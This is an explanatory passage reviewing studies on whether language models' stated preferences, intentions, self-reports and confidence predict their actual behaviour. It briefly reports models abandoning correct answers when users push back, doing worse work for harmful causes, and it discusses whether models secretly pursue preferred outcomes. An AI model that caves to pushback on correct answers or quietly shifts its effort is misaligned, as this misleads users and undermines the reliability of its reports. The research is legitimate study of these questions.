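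In the reading test, a user said that a correct answer would win $1,000 for an entity, then asked a yes/no question about a passage. Two of the five models were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. Two showed no clear relationship. The fifth had a negative correlation, which was significant at the researchers' preset threshold on a smaller set of questions but not on the main set.

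Even the correlation of 0.64 reflects a very small difference in accuracy. That model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not by how much. With thousands of questions for each entity, a tiny effect can produce a fairly regular ranking.

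Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, including 53 research tasks from the GAIA set and 16 security challenges from Cybench. They compared results for each model's five most preferred entities with results for its five least preferred, and found no significant difference for any model. However, if about half the runs succeeded, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be roughly 4 percentage points for GAIA and 7 for Cybench, which is too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one on the reading test.

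The experiment used preference strength, so it doesn't show whether certainty matters. The same data could help answer that, because each pair has five answers to the impact question and five to the donation question. A researcher could check whether pairs with unanimous answers about impact produce matching advice more often than the baseline predicts.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models put more effort into their work when a preferred outcome depends on it. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three areas, an outcome might be that 1,000 people from a certain country survive a terminal illness. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices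 left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and area.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders without seeing which outcome was in each prompt.

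Zhou and Ackerman varied other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect better work. In each row below, 50% means the change made no difference.

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Added appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

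The 95% interval for preferred outcomes ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small benefit is possible, but not one close to the effect of asking for effort. Asking for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, while a preferred outcome clearly improved it in none.

Zhou and Ackerman also tested several ways the experiment could have missed a real effect. The preferred outcomes didn't improve on a baseline prompt, but the appeal for effort easily beat it, so the models still had room to improve. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. Offering a preferred outcome was also no better than offering nothing, even when 1,000 lives were at stake. This counts against the possibility that the low-ranked outcomes motivated the models equally because saving lives in any country is good.

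One of these checks comes closest to testing whether certainty affects effort. Under the Thurstonian model, a wider utility gap between two outcomes generally means that the language model chooses the higher-utility one more consistently. If surer preferences guided effort more, the preferred side should have won more often when the gap was wider. The experiments found no sign of this trend (slope 0.004, 95% interval −0.012 to 0.020).

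### Whether an incentive is a fair test of a value

People often hold a value without letting it affect unrelated work. A nurse may strongly prefer one charity to another and still treat patients equally well whichever one the hospital is raising money for. We wouldn't conclude from this that her preference wasn't real. She may work equally hard in both cases because she also believes that everyone deserves good care.

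Something similar could explain the results for models. Developers train assistants to do good work for every user, so training would probably discourage a model from writing worse essays when it disliked the prize. Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may suppress preferences when a task involves helping a user. They also suggest that the preferences may be learned associations that produce a consistent ranking but are too shallow to affect much else. The experiments so far don't distinguish between these explanations.

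For the incentive to work, a model with a preference would also have to treat the sponsor's promise as real, connect better writing with a higher chance of winning, and then write differently. The appeal for effort avoids most of these steps because it is a direct request for better work. It produced longer texts, adding about 66 words to the average incident report, while a preferred outcome added fewer than 2. The comparison shows that the models could write in a way the judges liked better, but not that a model with a real preference would have done so.

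The harmful causes are an exception. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Even after excluding outright refusals, they found that the models did worse work for these causes. The consequences of a task can therefore affect how well a model does it. But the models may have done worse because training taught them to hold back on anything connected with harm, rather than because of how they rank outcomes.

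Zhou and Ackerman have good evidence that their fitted utilities don't work as incentives, which undermines the idea that a model secretly strives for whatever it ranks highest. Their results are weaker evidence about whether a model acts on a value when the task involves that value. A fairer test of honesty would give the model a chance to be honest. Whether it tells a grieving daughter the truth is much better evidence than whether it writes a better essay when the prize is a campaign against lying.

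### Intentions within and across conversations

Researchers can also bring the question closer to the conduct by asking about the exact behaviour they want to predict. In people, specific intentions have a correlation of about 0.47 with behaviour, compared with 0.20 or less for broad personality traits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked whether the same is true of models.

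The study compared a standard personality questionnaire, the Big Five, with questions about attitudes and intentions toward one action in one setting, based on the theory of planned behaviour. For a card game, for example, the model might be asked whether it intends to flip cards carefully. Eleven models answered the questions and then did four tasks: the card game, which measures risk-taking; a test of whether they go along with a wrong majority; a test of honesty about their own confidence; and a word-sorting test of implicit bias.

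The researchers ran each model about 54 times per task, varying the temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. They then tested whether stronger intentions or attitudes correlated with matching behaviour across the runs. The questions and the task were in the same conversation in one condition, while in the other the task began in a new conversation with the same settings.

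| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with the majority | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the average for the first three tasks was 0.40, within the usual range for people. The Big Five traits predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07. But for the majority test, the prediction disappeared once the model could no longer see its earlier answers.

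Kocielnik and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing each model's answers and behaviour between the two conditions. A model's reported intentions about going along with the majority were fairly similar in both (0.59), but its behaviour wasn't (−0.02). Having the questionnaire in the conversation changed what the model did. The questions described a particular policy, and models tended to adopt it although nothing told them to. This is another reason to test a value in a fresh conversation.

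In tests of implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias gave more stereotyped answers, and this result was stable. Kocielnik and colleagues expected it from research on people, where trying to suppress a bias can backfire. The self-reports do help predict the behaviour, but taking them at face value would lead to the opposite prediction.

Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive average correlation across conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. When the researchers gave the models detailed personas, self-reports became more stable between conversations in three quarters of cases, but no additional model became predictable, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, had already found that personas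 change what models report about themselves much more reliably than what they do.

These correlations compare runs of one model under slightly different settings, so a high correlation across conversations is quite hard to get. If a model always intended to resist the majority, and always did, there would be no variation to correlate. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that a model's intentions are unrelated to its usual behaviour. The fall from 0.47 to −0.07 is still informative, because both conditions used the same settings.

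Questionnaires designed for people may be a poor fit for language models, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, built one from the ways that models behave. It had 240 rating items and 60 scenarios, covering 12 candidate dimensions of behaviour. Contreras gave it to 25 models, and it didn't predict their behaviour either.

### When a self-description fits every model

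Some of these failures may occur because a model's description of itself isn't specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by having models predict how often they would behave in a certain way in different situations. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct exam answer when a user pushes back, for each exam subject. A good self-description should at least identify the subjects where the model gives in most often.

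Across nine evaluations and twelve model versions, Blandfort and Pawar found an average correlation of 0.04 between models' self-reports and their actual behaviour. The correlation was 0.16 when they asked the models the same question about capable AI agents in general. When the researchers showed the models the exact test questions, the average of other models' self-predictions matched a model's behaviour better than its own prediction did (0.35 against 0.24).

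Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. The predictions fit the model that made them only slightly better (0.27) than they fit the others (0.25), even though the models behaved differently. On some evaluations, models mostly found the same situations difficult, and nearly all the variation was common to them. On others, including tests of whether an agent follows company policy, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model.

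They suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text written about them. Neither pretraining nor preference training specifically rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. A tendency is also harder for a model to report than a single answer, because the information that produces an answer is present when the model computes it. How often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations emerges only from its responses in each one and isn't stored anywhere as a fact.

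A self-description can therefore look certain without being informative. In the pushback test, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time for every subject. Repeating the question would produce an answer entropy of zero, and the model might report high confidence in its answer. Blandfort and Pawar found that predictions were generally stable across repeated questions, so random variation doesn't explain the predictions' poor accuracy. If a model is 95% confident that it would never tell a comforting lie, that figure may reflect its confidence about how AI assistants are supposed to behave rather than about how it would behave itself.

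Asking the models about themselves did change their answers on evaluations of harmful behaviour, where they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that particular behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model partly learned to describe how it behaved before the training.

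Stating a value isn't quite the same as predicting one's own conduct. A model that answers "lying to her would be wrong" is making a claim about lying, which doesn't become false if the model later lies. The results from Blandfort and Pawar mainly count against questions that ask the model about itself, such as "would you lie to her?" and "how committed are you to honesty?" The preference questions in the donation experiment don't ask the model to describe itself, which may partly explain why they predicted advice so well.

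A model's earlier choices may predict its conduct better than its self-descriptions do. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the probability of a disease and, separately, decide whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From these answers they inferred how heavily each model weighed a missed case against a false alarm. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm and deferring isn't an option, a doctor should diagnose whenever the probability is above 20%. A model that reports this ratio but diagnoses only above 50% in effect treats the two errors as equally bad. All the models had trouble describing the trade-off that best explained their decisions.

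*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studied models in three games that set a player's own payoff against the good of the group. Preferences estimated from 15 standard economic tests didn't consistently predict how models played, but preferences estimated from play in one game helped predict play in the others. So models are somewhat consistent across situations, but standard tests can fail to detect it.

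### Confidence and declining to answer

On factual questions, there is good evidence that a model's certainty influences whether it answers at all. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes four related experiments. The researchers first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options and measured confidence from the token probabilities, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer, and told the models to choose it if none of the answers seemed clearly correct.

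GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence, which the researchers had measured before declining was possible, predicted which ones. The fitted relationship was roughly

$$P(\text{decline}) = \sigma\bigl(-4.87\,(c - 0.77)\bigr)$$

where $c$ is confidence and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into probabilities. At a confidence of 0.77, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline. The formula gives a 79% chance of declining at 0.50 and 35% at 0.90. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other factor the researchers tested, including how hard the question was.

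That could still be only a correlation, so they intervened on the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where it was confident and on 25 where it wasn't, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model answered new questions. At the strongest settings, it declined 66.5% of questions when steered toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence.

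The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it seems, because they defined confident questions partly by how little probability the model gave to declining, then included that probability in their measure of the change. Since the model always chose its most likely option, that measure is very close to the outcome it is meant to explain. The intervention clearly controls whether the model answers, but it may partly work by changing a general readiness to answer, not only confidence. The prediction from confidence measured beforehand doesn't have this problem, so the evidence for a real link between confidence and answering depends on both results.

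In another experiment, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. Raising the threshold made the models decline more often, but they didn't follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

Stated confidence and token-based confidence each predicted whether a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the other. This held in all four models tested, and it is the most useful result for comparing measures of certainty. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

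The same design would work for value questions if the model could leave the decision to the user instead of declining. A model trained to be neutral might also choose that option on contested topics, so the researcher would have to compare questions within a topic.

### How prediction falls with distance

The donation experiment is the best evidence that stated preferences predict conduct less well as the conduct becomes less like the question, because it compared different kinds of conduct using the same models and preferences. Preferences were linked most strongly to advice, less strongly to refusals, and weakly or not at all to task performance. The other experiments mostly fit this pattern. Models' stated intentions predicted their behaviour better in the same conversation than in a new one, and their confidence about a factual answer predicted whether they would give that answer.

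Conduct can be distant from a question in what it is about, in whether the model can still see its earlier answer, and in how much freedom the task allows. A request for donation advice leaves the model free to follow its preference, while a reading question has a correct answer that the model already gives almost nine times out of ten, so a preference can make little difference. This limited room for improvement can't be the whole explanation, because the writing tasks left plenty of room for better work and preferred outcomes still had no clear effect.

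The exceptions suggest that attitudes and preferences predict conduct mainly when the conduct depends on the same considerations. Attitudes toward honesty predicted honest behaviour even in a new conversation, and preferences that Abels and colleagues inferred from one game helped to predict play in another. In the writing competitions, however, the preferred outcome had nothing to do with how to write a good essay.

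A high certainty score on a general question about lying is therefore a poor substitute for testing a model with messages like the daughter's if a developer wants to know whether it will be honest with bereaved users. The score may still help the developer decide which situations to test first, but whether it does is unknown. These experiments measured how strongly models preferred outcomes, what they intended or how they described themselves, and none checked whether models were more likely to act on the value answers they were surest of.
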